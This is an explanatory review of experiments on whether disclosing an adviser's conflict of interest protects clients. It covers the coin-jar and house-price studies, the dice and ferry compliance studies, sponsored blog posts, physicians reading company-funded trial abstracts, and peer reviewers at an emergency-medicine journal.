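# Does disclosing a conflict of interest reduce bias in paid assessments?

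## What did the first experiments find?

A conflict of interest arises when someone who owes others an honest judgement also gains if the judgement goes a certain way. The usual remedy is disclosure, which means telling the people who rely on the judgement that the conflict exists. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used a laboratory experiment to test what effect this has. An estimator guessed the value of a jar of coins after receiving a suggestion from an adviser who had seen the jar more clearly. The experimenters chose whether the adviser gained when the estimator's guess was accurate or when it was high, and whether to tell the estimator which. Cain's doctoral dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the fullest account of the experiment, including the payoff schedules and the spread of the results.

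### The coin jars

The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University, who came in groups of six to ten. They were randomly assigned to be advisers (67) or estimators (80) and kept those roles for six rounds, each with a different jar. The jars held between $10.01 and $27.06 and averaged $18.16. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that every jar held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw it for about ten seconds, from about three feet away, while an experimenter carried it across the room and back. They knew that advisers had been given a range, but not what it was. Each adviser wrote a suggested value on a form. The experimenter then shuffled the forms and gave one to each estimator, so estimators didn't know whose advice they had received and advisers had no lasting clients.

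Estimators earned more for accuracy in every condition. A guess within 50 cents of the true value earned $5.00, and the payment fell by 50 cents for each further 50 cents of error, with nothing for a guess more than $5 out. Some advisers had aligned pay, on the same scale as their estimators. The others had a conflict of interest. They earned nothing unless the estimator guessed at least 50 cents too high, and their pay then rose with the size of the overestimate, from $1.00 to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. For some of the conflicted advisers, a note in bold, underlined, 14-point type directly beneath the suggestion disclosed that the adviser's pay depended on how high the estimator's guess was. For the rest, there was no note. The aligned advisers' forms also carried a note, about accuracy. At the end, one randomly drawn round paid out in cash, on top of a $7.50 base payment.

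Every adviser also wrote down a private best estimate, worth up to $2.00 if it was accurate. Readers can therefore distinguish what advisers believed from what they chose to send.

| Average per round | Aligned pay | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
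| Gap between suggestion and guess | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

People who know about a conflict can discount the advice, which means adjusting their reading of it to allow for the adviser's likely slant. Disclosure protects them only if it increases this discount by more than it makes advisers slant the advice. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure led advisers to raise their suggestions by an average of $4.00, while estimators increased their discount by only $2.67, so the average guess rose by $1.33. Estimators guessed about $6 below the suggestion when they knew about the conflict, compared with about $3 when it was hidden. Conflicted advisers exaggerated their own private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by $7.10 when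 it was disclosed. Disclosure reduced estimators' earnings by 34 cents a round, roughly a fifth of what they earned under a hidden conflict, and increased advisers' earnings by 36 cents.

Individual estimators were less accurate under disclosure, even though their average guess, $18.14, almost exactly matched the average value of the jars. Their typical miss grew from $5.14 to $6.69 because their guesses scattered more widely around that average. Nearly everybody underestimates coins in a jar, and even the aligned advisers, who had no motive to distort their advice, put the jars at $15.62. Inflated advice therefore happened to bring the average guess closer to the truth. Estimators who distrusted the advice had only a ten-second look at the jar to rely on, and those who trusted it had a number $7 higher than the adviser's own estimate.

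Cain dealt with the underestimation by recalculating the results as if each jar were worth what the aligned advisers privately thought it was worth. With this adjustment, disclosure lowered estimators' earnings from $1.89 to $1.42 and raised advisers' earnings from $2.08 to $2.60, and both differences were statistically significant. On the actual coin values, the earnings differences just miss the usual 5% threshold (p = .052 for estimators, .07 for advisers). The increases in the advice's slant and the estimators' errors are significant without any adjustment, but the increases in discounting and in the average guess are not. The 2005 results are therefore firm evidence that disclosure made advice more slanted and estimates less accurate, but only suggestive evidence that it changed earnings.

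Cain's means and standard deviations imply that disclosure raised suggestions by about 0.6 of a standard deviation and cut estimators' earnings by a little under 0.5. Psychologists would call both effects medium. The analysis excludes two extreme suggestions, $0.01 and $4,000, both made by one adviser in the disclosed group. The remaining suggestions ranged from $2.75 to $96, though every adviser knew that no jar held more than $30.

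Estimators did not improve with experience. In the last three rounds, the experimenters announced the true value of each jar after the estimators had guessed, and showed advisers how an estimator had responded to their previous suggestion. Estimators earned slightly less in those rounds than in the earlier ones ($1.35 against $1.64), and advisers earned slightly more ($1.75 against $1.61). Neither difference was significant, and Cain warns against drawing strong conclusions from three rounds.

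### Strategy or licence?

Two explanations fit the coin-jar results equally well. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, raising their numbers because they expect the estimator to discount them. Or disclosure may give advisers a moral licence, because misleading someone who has been warned feels fair. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) reported four more studies in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, and examined these mechanisms one at a time in Studies 1 and 2.

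Study 1 examined how advisers respond strategically to disclosure. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that many of the advisers who changed their advice in response to disclosure slanted it further, as strategic exaggeration predicts. A smaller group toned their advice down because they thought an estimator who knew about the conflict would dismiss an obviously inflated number. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strategic restraint, and it is what advocates of disclosure hope for. Both groups based their advice on how they expected the estimator to react. The average effect of disclosure therefore depends on how many advisers are of each kind, and it could reverse with different advisers or in a setting where inflated advice is easier to spot.

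Study 2 examined moral licensing, and participants made a moral judgement instead of giving advice. According to *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020), participants in the adviser's role rated how ethical it would be to mislead someone about the number of jelly beans in a jar by deliberately giving a figure outside a range that contained the true number. They judged misleading advice less unethical if a disclosure came before it. Loewenstein and colleagues describe this as strong evidence for moral licensing.

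The ratings are strong evidence about attitudes, but they do not establish that the same attitude produced the extra $4.00 in the coin-jar experiment, since people may excuse conduct they would not engage in themselves. People could also rate misleading someone who has been warned as less wrong simply because it probably does less harm, without feeling any freer to do it. The two studies make both mechanisms credible, but they do not show how much of the extra slant each one caused.

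### House prices

Study 3 focused on the people receiving advice. It fixed the main flaw of the coin-jar task by using something participants could judge reasonably well. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four houses near the Carnegie Mellon campus in Pittsburgh. An earlier write-up of this experiment in Cain's dissertation lists 261 participants, of whom 126 were advisers and 135 were estimators.

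Advisers and estimators both received a photograph, a map and basic facts about each house, such as floor area, age and number of bedrooms. Advisers also had the tax authorities' valuation of the house, along with valuations and recent sale prices for comparable houses nearby. This time each adviser kept the same estimator for all four rounds, and before rounds three and four everyone learned the true price of the previous house. Half of the conditions repeated those of the coin jar experiment, with conflicted advisers whose conflict was either hidden or disclosed. In the other half, the advisers' interests were aligned with the estimators', and this was also either hidden or disclosed. Advisers who had to disclose their interests copied out a sentence by hand under their suggestion. It began "As an advisor, I am required to inform you".

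The pay followed the earlier pattern at a larger scale. Estimators earned $5.00 for a guess within $2,500 of the sale price and nothing if they were more than $25,000 off. Conflicted advisers earned $1.00 once the estimator's guess was $5,000 too high and $5.50 once it was $50,000 too high.

Disclosure made almost no difference among aligned advisers, who suggested $204,331 on average without it and $204,640 with it, so writing out a disclosure does not in itself raise the figures. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,138 when the conflict was hidden and $255,394 when it was disclosed. Their private estimates were almost identical in the two groups, at $203,205 and $203,939. They knew roughly what the houses were worth and deliberately suggested about $33,000 more when the conflict was hidden and about $51,000 more when it was disclosed.

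Estimators also discounted more when the conflict was disclosed, and in this experiment the increase was statistically significant. Their guesses averaged $11,216 below the suggestion they received when the conflict was hidden and $25,609 below it when the conflict was disclosed. Disclosure thus increased discounting by about $14,400, but it increased the advisers' slant by roughly $19,300, and the average guess rose by about $8,400, from $221,209 to $229,605. (The figures do not subtract exactly because nine advisers' suggestions each went to two estimators and count twice on the estimators' side.) The rise in the average guess was not itself statistically significant (p = .23), but the houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, so higher guesses were less accurate here.

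Estimators earned $1.86 a house when their advisers' interests were aligned with theirs, $1.37 when advisers had an undisclosed conflict, and $0.87 when the conflict was disclosed. Disclosure reduced their earnings by 50 cents, a significant difference and about as much as the conflict itself had cost them. Advisers earned more with disclosure, $2.98 against $2.67, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

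The effect on advisers' suggestions was about 0.4 of a standard deviation, smaller than the effect in the coin jars. Disclosure also widened the spread of the advice, from a standard deviation of about $36,000 to one of about $56,000, as one would expect if some advisers exaggerated more while others held back. Cain reports that the difference in suggestions was significant at the 5% level in an analysis of all four groups. A plain comparison of the two conflicted groups, allowing for their unequal spread, gives a p-value of about .07 for the raw suggestions and just under .05 for exaggeration above the private estimate, which is close enough to the threshold that the result needs repeating.

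FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, lists one direct replication of the 2011 paper's house-price experiment, by Sunita Sah in 2019, and records it as successful. Advisers again gave more biased advice when they had to disclose. Sah found that disclosure had little or no effect on estimators' guesses, their accuracy or how much they discounted the advice. Sah reads the original results as equally weak on these points, which is hard to reconcile with the significant discounting reported in the dissertation. When Sah pooled the two experiments, estimators still came out financially worse off with disclosure. As with the coin jars, there is good evidence that compelled disclosure made these advisers' advice more biased, but weaker evidence about how it affected their clients.

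### Could anything make estimators discount enough?

In an unpublished experiment described in Cain's dissertation, Cain and Don Moore found that a warning can achieve little even when no adviser is there to react to it. They asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, and offered prizes for accuracy. Before each answer, the students saw a suggested figure that was 50% too high or 50% too low. The researchers told some students that the suggestions came from someone trying to get them to answer too high, others that the person wanted them to answer too low, and others that the figures were random. The rest read a vague warning, like those brokers print, that the source may have been trying to sway them one way or another. The suggestions moved the students' scores by about 0.7 of a standard deviation. The wording of the warning made no detectable difference,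 even when it gave the direction of the bias.

Study 4 of the 2011 paper found that adding a second, unconflicted adviser did help. People who received only one piece of conflicted advice took it more or less at face value, whether or not they knew about the conflict. Those who also heard from an unconflicted adviser gave the conflicted advice less weight. Loewenstein and colleagues caution that this seemed to work only when the honest advice was labelled as unbiased, the other advice was labelled as conflicted and was visibly slanted, and both arrived at the same time. Few patients or investors get two opinions together with each adviser's incentives disclosed.

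Christopher Robertson, a law professor, replicated and extended the 2005 design and reached a similar conclusion. In *Biased Advice* (2010), he found that a disclosure rule improved lay people's decisions when unbiased advisers were also available, and that the presence of an unbiased adviser mattered more than anything else he tested. He also found that disclosure can hurt people by persuading them to ignore a conflicted adviser whose advice is sound, a harm that the coin-jar experiment could not show. Conflicted advisers gave sound advice in most of the cases in his data.

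### What the laboratory left out

The participants in the coin-jar and house-price experiments came from a single university, and each conflicted group had between 20 and 45 people in each role. The sums were tiny. In the coin-jar experiment, the harm to an estimator was 34 cents in a round that had a one in six chance of paying out. Advisers and estimators were anonymous to one another. They were paired at random in the coin-jar experiment. In the house-price experiment they stayed together for only four rounds, and an estimator who felt cheated could neither leave nor complain. No adviser had a professional code, a licence to lose or a reputation outside the experiment. Later experiments have added reputations and penalties, including Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which used the coin-jar task again.

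Cain responds to several of these objections. Real advisers do have more to gain from honesty, such as clients, reputation and staying out of prison, but they also have far more to gain from distortion than a student who might make $5.50. Real clients can seek a second opinion, but that takes time and effort, and the first number they heard may still influence them. Feedback is rarer outside the laboratory. Few home buyers learn what the houses they turned down eventually sold for. Cain has less to say in reply about the form of the disclosure. In both main experiments it was compulsory and came after the advice, when the suggested number had already had its effect. An adviser who volunteers the same information might behave differently, and so might the client.

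The most awkward limit of the coin-jar experiments is that they mostly tested deliberate bias. The experimenters explicitly paid conflicted advisers for misleading people, and the advisers' private estimates show that they understood this and mostly did it knowingly. Yet Cain and his co-authors have long argued that conflicts of interest in the professions work mainly through unconscious bias, in doctors and auditors who sincerely believe their own advice. Cain and Banker use this argument to criticise experiments in which disclosure reduced bias, because those experiments studied detectable lying. The objection also applies in part to the coin jars, and they concede that some of the earlier work looked at intentional bias. They respond that the coin-jar advisers had plausible deniability. The range was wide enough, at $10 to $30, that an estimator who received a high number could not tell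 a lie from an honest mistake, and real clients are usually in the same position. This describes the estimator's position fairly, but it leaves open how a sincerely biased adviser would respond to having to disclose, since strategic exaggeration requires a person to know that they are exaggerating.

### What the authors concluded about transparency

Cain and colleagues did not oppose disclosure because of these findings, but they argued that nobody should assume it helps. They wrote in 2005 that it may fail to solve the problem and "may sometimes even make matters worse". Cain says it would be a mistake to conclude from the two main experiments that disclosure is generally counterproductive.

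The dissertation also argues that disclosure can backfire only if advisers have room to make their advice worse, they are willing to do so, and the audience fails to correct for it. If the advice is fixed in advance or already as slanted as it can be, disclosure can do little harm and may help. If the audience knows how much to discount the advice, the extra slant doesn't mislead them. Cain expects this correction from institutional investors, experienced lawyers and managers in government agencies, who deal with conflicted advice repeatedly, but not from patients or home buyers.

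Loewenstein and colleagues go further in disclosure's favour, calling it "inherently desirable" whatever it does to outcomes, because people deserve accurate information when they make decisions. But they worry that a disclosure rule will take the place of removing the conflict. Nine years later, Cain and Banker call this perhaps the most consequential of the perverse effects, though a less psychologically complex one. Cain gives the example of American accounting firms that sold consulting services to the companies they audited. The firms fought a ban on the practice, insisting that disclosure would be adequate. Congress eventually imposed the ban after Enron and WorldCom collapsed.

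## Why do people follow advice they know is conflicted?

To discount conflicted advice correctly, a client has to work out how far the conflict has shifted the adviser's recommendation. A disclosure shows which way the adviser's incentive points, and sometimes how many dollars are at stake, but the same bonus may shift one adviser's recommendation a lot and another's not at all. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that clients need a mental model of how advisers respond both to incentives and to having to disclose them. People who lack one may ignore the disclosure. Others guess, which fits the wide scatter of estimates in the coin-jar experiment.

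People tend to start from the figure in front of them and adjust too little, even when they know it may be wrong. Psychologists call this anchoring, and it is probably why knowing the direction of the bias didn't help the students in Cain's factual-question experiment.

People also think conflicts are less likely to affect their own adviser than others. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) cites a 1998 survey in which many patients accepted that conflicts of interest might affect doctors in general, but few could imagine them affecting their own doctor. This may be partly because people think of a conflict as a temptation to cheat, when much of the bias is unintentional. A patient who thinks this way and is sure her doctor is honest sees no need to correct for bias.

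These errors explain why a warning may have little effect, but not why it would make people more likely to take the advice, especially advice they can see for themselves is bad.

### The worse of two dice

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found this in six experiments. In the first, 240 members of the public came to a research truck parked in Pittsburgh, and the researchers randomly assigned half to be advisers and half to be "choosers". Each chooser picked one of two dice to roll for a prize. The best prize on die A was a $20 Amazon voucher, while nothing on die B was worth more than about $5. In a pilot survey, 98% of people preferred die A. Choosers saw the full list of prizes for both dice before they decided, so they needed no expertise to tell which was better.

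The adviser wrote a recommendation on a form before meeting the chooser, handed it over, and watched the chooser circle die A or die B. Advisers with a conflict of interest got to roll a die themselves only if the chooser took die B. Some of them had to copy out a disclosure, which ended "so it is in my interest that you choose die B". The others were told not to mention the conflict. Advisers without a conflict nearly always recommended die A, and 93% of their choosers took it. Among conflicted advisers, 77% of those who kept quiet and 88% of those who disclosed recommended die B, a difference that could be due to chance.

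When a conflicted adviser recommended die B, 53% of choosers took it if the conflict was hidden and 81% if the adviser disclosed it. Choosers who had read a disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice, but they also felt more pressure to help the adviser and more discomfort about rejecting the recommendation. Advisers who had disclosed were more likely to think that the chooser felt pressure to help them, though they also rated their own advice as more honest.

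Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect, after the American word for a street beggar. Many people cross the road to avoid a beggar but give money if they meet one face to face. Similarly, an adviser who says "I gain if you choose B" can seem to be asking the client for a favour, and both know the client has heard the request.

Later experiments raised the stakes, gave advisers information that choosers lacked, and let some choosers decide in private. The table shows how many choosers took the worse die after an adviser recommended it.

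| Setting | Conflict hidden | Adviser disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Small prizes | 53% | 81% |
| Larger prizes, up to $50 | 36% | 82% |
| Adviser knew of a prize that the chooser couldn't see | 64% | 87% |
| Chooser decided in front of the adviser | 28% | 88% |
| Same choosers, free to change their minds once the adviser had left | 28% | 50% |
| Chooser decided in private from the start | 15% | 59% |

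Larger prizes reduced the number of people who followed bad advice when the conflict was hidden, but not when it was disclosed. Each percentage is based on only 22 to 40 people, so the figures are rough. Still, disclosure significantly increased compliance in every row except the one where choosers could reconsider.

Some choosers might have taken die B out of kindness, because they knew the adviser would otherwise get nothing. Sah and colleagues doubt that this was the main motive, since disclosure did not make choosers like the advisers more or rate them as more honest. Their statistical analysis suggests that disclosure affected choices by making choosers feel pressured, but choosers answered the questions about pressure after choosing, and some may have been explaining a decision they already regretted. The experiments that changed who made the disclosure are better evidence.

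### Who discloses, and who is watching

In the third experiment, some choosers learned about the conflict from a note in their instructions instead of from the adviser. The note asked them not to mention it. When the adviser recommended die B, 52% of these choosers took it, compared with 84% of those whose adviser disclosed the conflict in person. Both groups had about equally low trust in the advice.

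The fourth experiment tested whether it mattered that the adviser knew the chooser had been told of the conflict. When advisers disclosed the conflict in person, 92% of choosers followed the bad recommendation. When a note disclosed it and said the adviser knew the chooser had been told, 72% did. When the note said the adviser did not know, 47% did. Choosers in all three groups had the same facts and the same chance to help the adviser. The groups differed in what the adviser could infer from a refusal, so generosity alone cannot explain the results.

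Privacy and time to reconsider also helped. Of the choosers who took die B in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, 43% switched to die A after the adviser left. Among those whose adviser had not disclosed the conflict, nobody who took die B switched.

Sah and colleagues recommend that a third party make the disclosure, and that clients decide away from the adviser and have an impersonal way to say no. Loewenstein and colleagues apply this to medicine, suggesting that patients have time at home before deciding whether to enter a clinical trial, for example. These are sensible ways to relieve the pressure, but the experiments do not show that they make disclosure protect clients. Choosers who decided in private were still about four times as likely to take the worse die if their adviser had disclosed the conflict than if the adviser had not. They knew the adviser would find out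 a few days later, when a voucher either arrived or didn't, and some may really have wanted to help.

The evidence for third-party disclosure has a similar gap, because neither experiment that tested it included a group whose adviser's conflict stayed hidden. The compliance rates of 52% and 47% are close to the 53% for hidden conflicts in the first experiment, which used slightly different prizes. On that rough comparison, choosers who learned of the conflict from a third party were about as likely to follow the advice as those who were told nothing.

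### The fear of making an accusation

A patient who doesn't much care whether the doctor earns a referral fee may still follow the doctor's advice to avoid seeming to call the doctor dishonest. Suppose a doctor recommends a clinical trial and the patient would rather stay on the current drug. Without a disclosure, a refusal could have many innocent explanations. Once the doctor has mentioned a fee for enrolling patients, refusing can look like an accusation. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2019) names this fear and distinguishes it from the panhandler effect, in which the client is afraid of seeming unhelpful.

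The fear of insulting an adviser and the fear of seeming mean should arise in different relationships. The first, insinuation anxiety, depends on an assumption that the adviser is on the client's side, as with a doctor or a friend who is selling a car. Buyers don't expect a used-car dealer to be impartial, so they can refuse without insulting the dealer, but they may still feel mean if the dealer needs one more sale to keep the job.

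Three of the four experiments in *Insinuation Anxiety* asked people to imagine being a patient while they listened to a recorded doctor. In the first, 112 people heard the doctor recommend a clinical trial, and some also heard him disclose that the drug's manufacturer would pay him a referral fee. Participants rated how much they would worry that refusing would make the doctor think they saw him as biased. Those who heard the disclosure worried more (an average of 3.13 versus 2.41 on a five-point scale) and reported less trust, but the two groups were about equally willing to follow his advice.

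The second experiment, with 785 participants, compared three ways of disclosing a conflict. Some participants heard about it from the doctor, some heard the same words and read that the law required him to say them, and others read about it on a sheet from the receptionist. The legal requirement made no difference. The sheet raised insinuation anxiety roughly half as much as the doctor's own disclosure, though the difference was only borderline significant. All three versions made participants less willing to follow the advice, and the sheet had the largest effect. Disclosure also reduced participants' wish to help the doctor, whereas a panhandler effect would have increased it.

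In the third, the doctor had a career interest because he needed more patients for a study he hoped to publish. Disclosure again raised anxiety and lowered both trust and willingness to join the study. Whether he described his benefit as modest or tremendous made no detectable difference. A doctor who said he had nothing to gain earned more trust than one who didn't mention whether he would benefit.

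Insinuation anxiety rose in all three experiments, but compliance didn't increase in any of them. In the second and third, the average participant still leaned towards disagreeing that they would worry about offending the doctor. Sah and colleagues suspect that people who only imagine refusing someone underestimate how awkward it would feel.

An experiment tested this on a ferry between Connecticut and Long Island. A man offered passengers $5 to complete a short survey. Afterwards, they could take the $5 or instead enter a lottery that paid between $0 and $10, with an average of $4.72. The man earned 50 cents whenever someone chose the lottery.

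When the adviser gave no advice, 8% of passengers chose the lottery. When he recommended it, 20% did. The share was 17% when he warned that there was some risk before recommending it, and 42% when he first disclosed that he would get a small bonus if they picked it. The warning took about as long as the disclosure, so a longer conversation alone does not explain the extra compliance.

The ferry experiment provides stronger evidence that disclosure increased compliance than it does for why. Passengers trusted the man less after the disclosure, but the rise in insinuation anxiety fell just short of statistical significance. The effect appeared only among women. When the man recommended the lottery, 15% of women took it if he had not disclosed his conflict and 47% if he had. Among men, the figures were 32% and 29%. The researchers had not predicted this difference, each of those groups included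 only 20 to 25 men, and the same man delivered all the advice. The lottery was worth only 28 cents less on average than the alternative, so complying cost passengers little.

In both sets of experiments, disclosure increased compliance only when adviser and client had met. Readers who disregard a published assessment are unlikely to offend the assessor, who will usually never know, so the panhandler effect and insinuation anxiety should have little influence on them. Users who deal with an assessor regularly and would have to explain why they disregarded its findings might feel some of the same pressure, but these experiments did not test that.

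### When there is only a page to read

Anchoring and not knowing the likely slant don't depend on personal contact, so they can affect a reader as easily as a patient. Readers may also take a disclosure as a recommendation. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found this in five experiments and a field study of blogs. They argue that readers took the disclosure as a hint that the blogger was an expert, and that this made the post more persuasive.

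In one experiment described in *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023), young adults read a popular blogger's post about making small rooms look bigger, which also praised an apartment-search website. Some readers saw a disclosure in large bold type that the website had paid for the review. They trusted the blogger more than readers who saw no disclosure, and were more inclined to follow her advice and visit the website. Fewer than half of them could later recall the disclosure. In another experiment, asking readers to write down their thoughts about the disclosure made the post less persuasive, but often still at least as persuasive as a post with no disclosure. Thinking about the conflict removed the extra trust that disclosure had produced, but didn't necessarily make readers sceptical.

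The field study covered more than 150,000 posts from leading fashion and beauty blogs. Only 346 disclosed a conflict, and those drew more positive comments than the rest. Because bloggers chose when to disclose, the posts with disclosures may have differed in other ways too.

Disclosing a bias can also make patients more likely to choose the treatment their doctor favours. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied surgeons who told men with early prostate cancer that surgeons are biased towards surgery. In more than 250 recorded consultations, 71% of the patients who heard this had surgery, compared with 26% of those who didn't. When the researchers randomly assigned about 450 men to watch a video with or without such a statement, the figures were 74% and 65%. The smaller gap in the randomised experiment suggests that most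 of the difference between real patients had another cause, such as which surgeons chose to disclose their bias. Men who saw the disclosure in the experiment also had more trust in the surgeon's expertise. The result may not apply to financial conflicts of interest, because the surgeons' bias came from their training, which also implies knowledge of surgery.

An online experiment on sponsored product reviews, however, *Effects of Different Sponsorship Disclosure Message Types on Consumers' Trust and Attitudes*, found that disclosure lowered trust in the reviewer. Research on YouTube suggests that the effect also depends on what the audience expects. Levitt (2026), in *Do FTC affiliate disclosures activate persuasion knowledge and build credibility on YouTube*, reports work by Jingwen Zhang, Stephanie Lee and Yong Tan on technology reviewers who earned money when viewers bought through their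 links. In 2017 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, told such reviewers to disclose these arrangements. Viewers' engagement with the videos then fell overall, but among reviewers with paid links, those who disclosed did better than those who didn't. In a follow-up experiment, viewers found a reviewer more credible when he disclosed. Zhang argues that viewers had learned that paid links were common and gave credit for honesty. Neither result shows that the reviews were more accurate or that viewers bought better products.

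Readers who do think about a conflict can make the opposite mistake and discount good advice. Sah and Feiler (2020), in *Conflict of Interest Disclosure With High-Quality Advice*, call this the disclosure penalty. They adapted the dice task so that the adviser always recommended the better option and gave the advice in writing online. In the first experiment, the adviser's bonus also depended on the client choosing the better option, so their interests were not opposed. Even so, a one-sentence disclosure reduced the share of clients who chose it from 93% to 85% and raised the share who wanted a different adviser next time from 14% to 33%.

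Uncertainty about the advice cannot explain the whole reaction to disclosure, because the reaction persisted among clients who could see every possible prize. Among these clients, 13% picked the worse portfolio after a disclosure, compared with 4% without one. In a second experiment, clients chose between a guaranteed sum and whatever share of $10 the same adviser had left for them. To avoid relying on the adviser, those who had read a disclosure would accept about 56 cents less than those who had not. Sah and Feiler conclude that people see having a conflict as evidence of bad character, whatever the quality of the advice. Clients responded no better to an adviser who seemed to disclose the conflict voluntarily.

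Sah and Feiler attribute the difference between their results and the blog results to attention. Their clients had little to look at besides the recommendation and the disclosure, while the blog's readers were thinking about small apartments. A prominent disclosure in a short assessment is therefore more likely to lower trust, while one surrounded by other interesting material may raise it, and neither reaction depends much on the quality of the advice.

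The penalty disappeared when the advice went against the adviser's own interest. Sah and Feiler changed the bonus so that advisers earned it only if clients took the worse portfolio, but had the advisers recommend the better one. About the same share of clients then wanted to switch with disclosure (20%) as without it (19%). They think suspicion of the conflict and admiration for an adviser who gave up money cancelled each other out. The YouTube findings fit this, since disclosure was more helpful to reviewers whose reviews were more negative.

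When clients also learned that the researchers had assigned the bonus and the adviser had no say in it, trust was higher than with no disclosure at all. The same happened in a medical scenario where a doctor advised against a scan and mentioned that, as in most hospitals, he would have been paid for doing it. In both tests the advisers were giving up money, so the results don't show whether the explanation would help an adviser who profits from giving good advice.

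## Do expert readers discount better?

Many assessments go to professionals, who ought to discount for bias better than students or blog readers do. They are trained to judge evidence, and they usually read alone, without the pressure clients feel in front of an adviser. Medicine provides the most direct tests, because journals publish authors' financial ties with their research and doctors use that research to choose treatments.

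Doctors have reason to be wary of company-funded trials. Scientific American's *Can the Source of Funding for Medical Research Affect the Results?* describes an analysis by Paul Ridker and Jose Torres of heart trials published in three leading journals between 2000 and 2005. The newer treatment did better in 67% of the trials funded only by companies and in 49% of those with non-profit funding. Part of the gap may arise because companies test more promising treatments, so readers can't use it to determine how much to discount a company-funded result.

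### Invented drugs

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent trial summaries to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, and 269 replied. Each physician read three short abstracts about invented drugs for cholesterol, diabetes and heart disease. The researchers asked them to assume that regulators had approved the drugs and that insurance would cover them.

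The abstracts came in versions of high, medium and low rigour. In the strongest version of the cholesterol trial, patients took either the new drug or an established one for three years. Neither they nor their doctors knew which, and the researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths. In the weakest version, the trial lasted four months and compared the drug with "usual care", everyone knew who was taking what, and the researchers measured only cholesterol. At the end, each abstract either named no funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the American government's medical research agency), or disclosed a grant from a large drug company for which the lead author was also a consultant. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each physician's three abstracts covered the full range of both rigour and funding.

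The physicians recognised good methods. On a seven-point scale of willingness to prescribe, the odds of a higher score were nearly five times as great for a high-rigour trial as for a low-rigour one. They also reacted to the funder. MDedge reports that company funding reduced the odds of a higher score by 32% compared with no named funder, while low rigour reduced them by 36% compared with medium rigour. Physicians were about half as willing to prescribe a drug from a company-funded trial as one from an NIH-funded trial. That comparison may exaggerate their distrust of companies, because NIH grants are hard to win and some physicians may have taken NIH funding as a sign of quality.

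Expert readers marked down rigorous company-funded trials about as much as weak ones, Kesselheim said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2012). They also rated a trial's methods as less rigorous when a company had paid for it, even though the methods were described the same way.

### Should rigour cancel the discount?

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the study, but its editor-in-chief at the time, Jeffrey Drazen, thought the physicians were wrong to react this way. In an editorial called "Believe the Data", he argued that readers should judge a trial by its design, its data and the fairness of its reporting, regardless of who paid for it. He pointed out that government-funded researchers also have careers to advance.

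*Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on NEJM's blog, defends physicians who are skeptical of company-funded trials. A company can leave a negative trial unpublished, swap the main outcome for one that looks better, or compare its drug with a weak rival. It can do this even when the trial is large, randomised and blinded, and an abstract is too short to report every decision behind the trial.

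Whether an equal discount makes sense therefore depends on the source of the bias. Blinding and a long follow-up protect against some kinds of bias, and a reader worried mainly about those should discount a rigorous trial less. But neither corrects for trials a company never published, so a reader worried about missing results has reason to discount strong and weak trials alike. The experiment can't show whether 32% was too much or too little, because the drugs were invented and had no true effect to compare with the physicians' judgements. The Incidental Economist says that some discount is rational for real trials too, but that nobody knows how large it should be.

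Kesselheim and colleagues called disclosure important but put more weight on open protocols and data, full reporting of results and independent review of the outcomes, so that readers would not have to guess how much to discount a study.

### Real manuscripts

*Effect of revealing authors’ conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*, in which 838 peer reviewers assessed 1,480 manuscripts between June 2014 and January 2018.

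Software randomly chose whether the first reviewer of each manuscript would see the authors' conflict declarations, then alternated for later reviewers, so some reviewers of the same manuscript could see the declarations while others didn't. The declarations arrived in the authors' exact words, in a separate email within a day of the reviewer getting the manuscript. Reviewers didn't know who the authors were, and the editors handling the manuscripts didn't know about the trial.

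The main outcome was the score, from 1 to 5, for how desirable the paper was for publication.

| Manuscripts | Saw declarations | Did not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 888 analysed | 2.74 | 2.70 | 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.14) |
| 569 with no declared conflict | 2.62 | 2.62 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) |
| 319 with a declared conflict | 2.96 | 2.85 | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| 115 with commercial funding | 2.88 | 2.85 | 0.03 (−0.24 to 0.30) |

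None of these differences is statistically significant, and in each case the reviewers who saw the declarations gave slightly higher scores. In earlier research, the journal's editors had typically said they would need a difference of at least 0.4 points to change their decision on a paper. The results rule out a reduction that large, even for the small group of papers with commercial funding. Reviewers also scored seven narrower qualities, such as methods and objectivity, and seeing the declarations did not lower any of those scores by more than a trivial amount.

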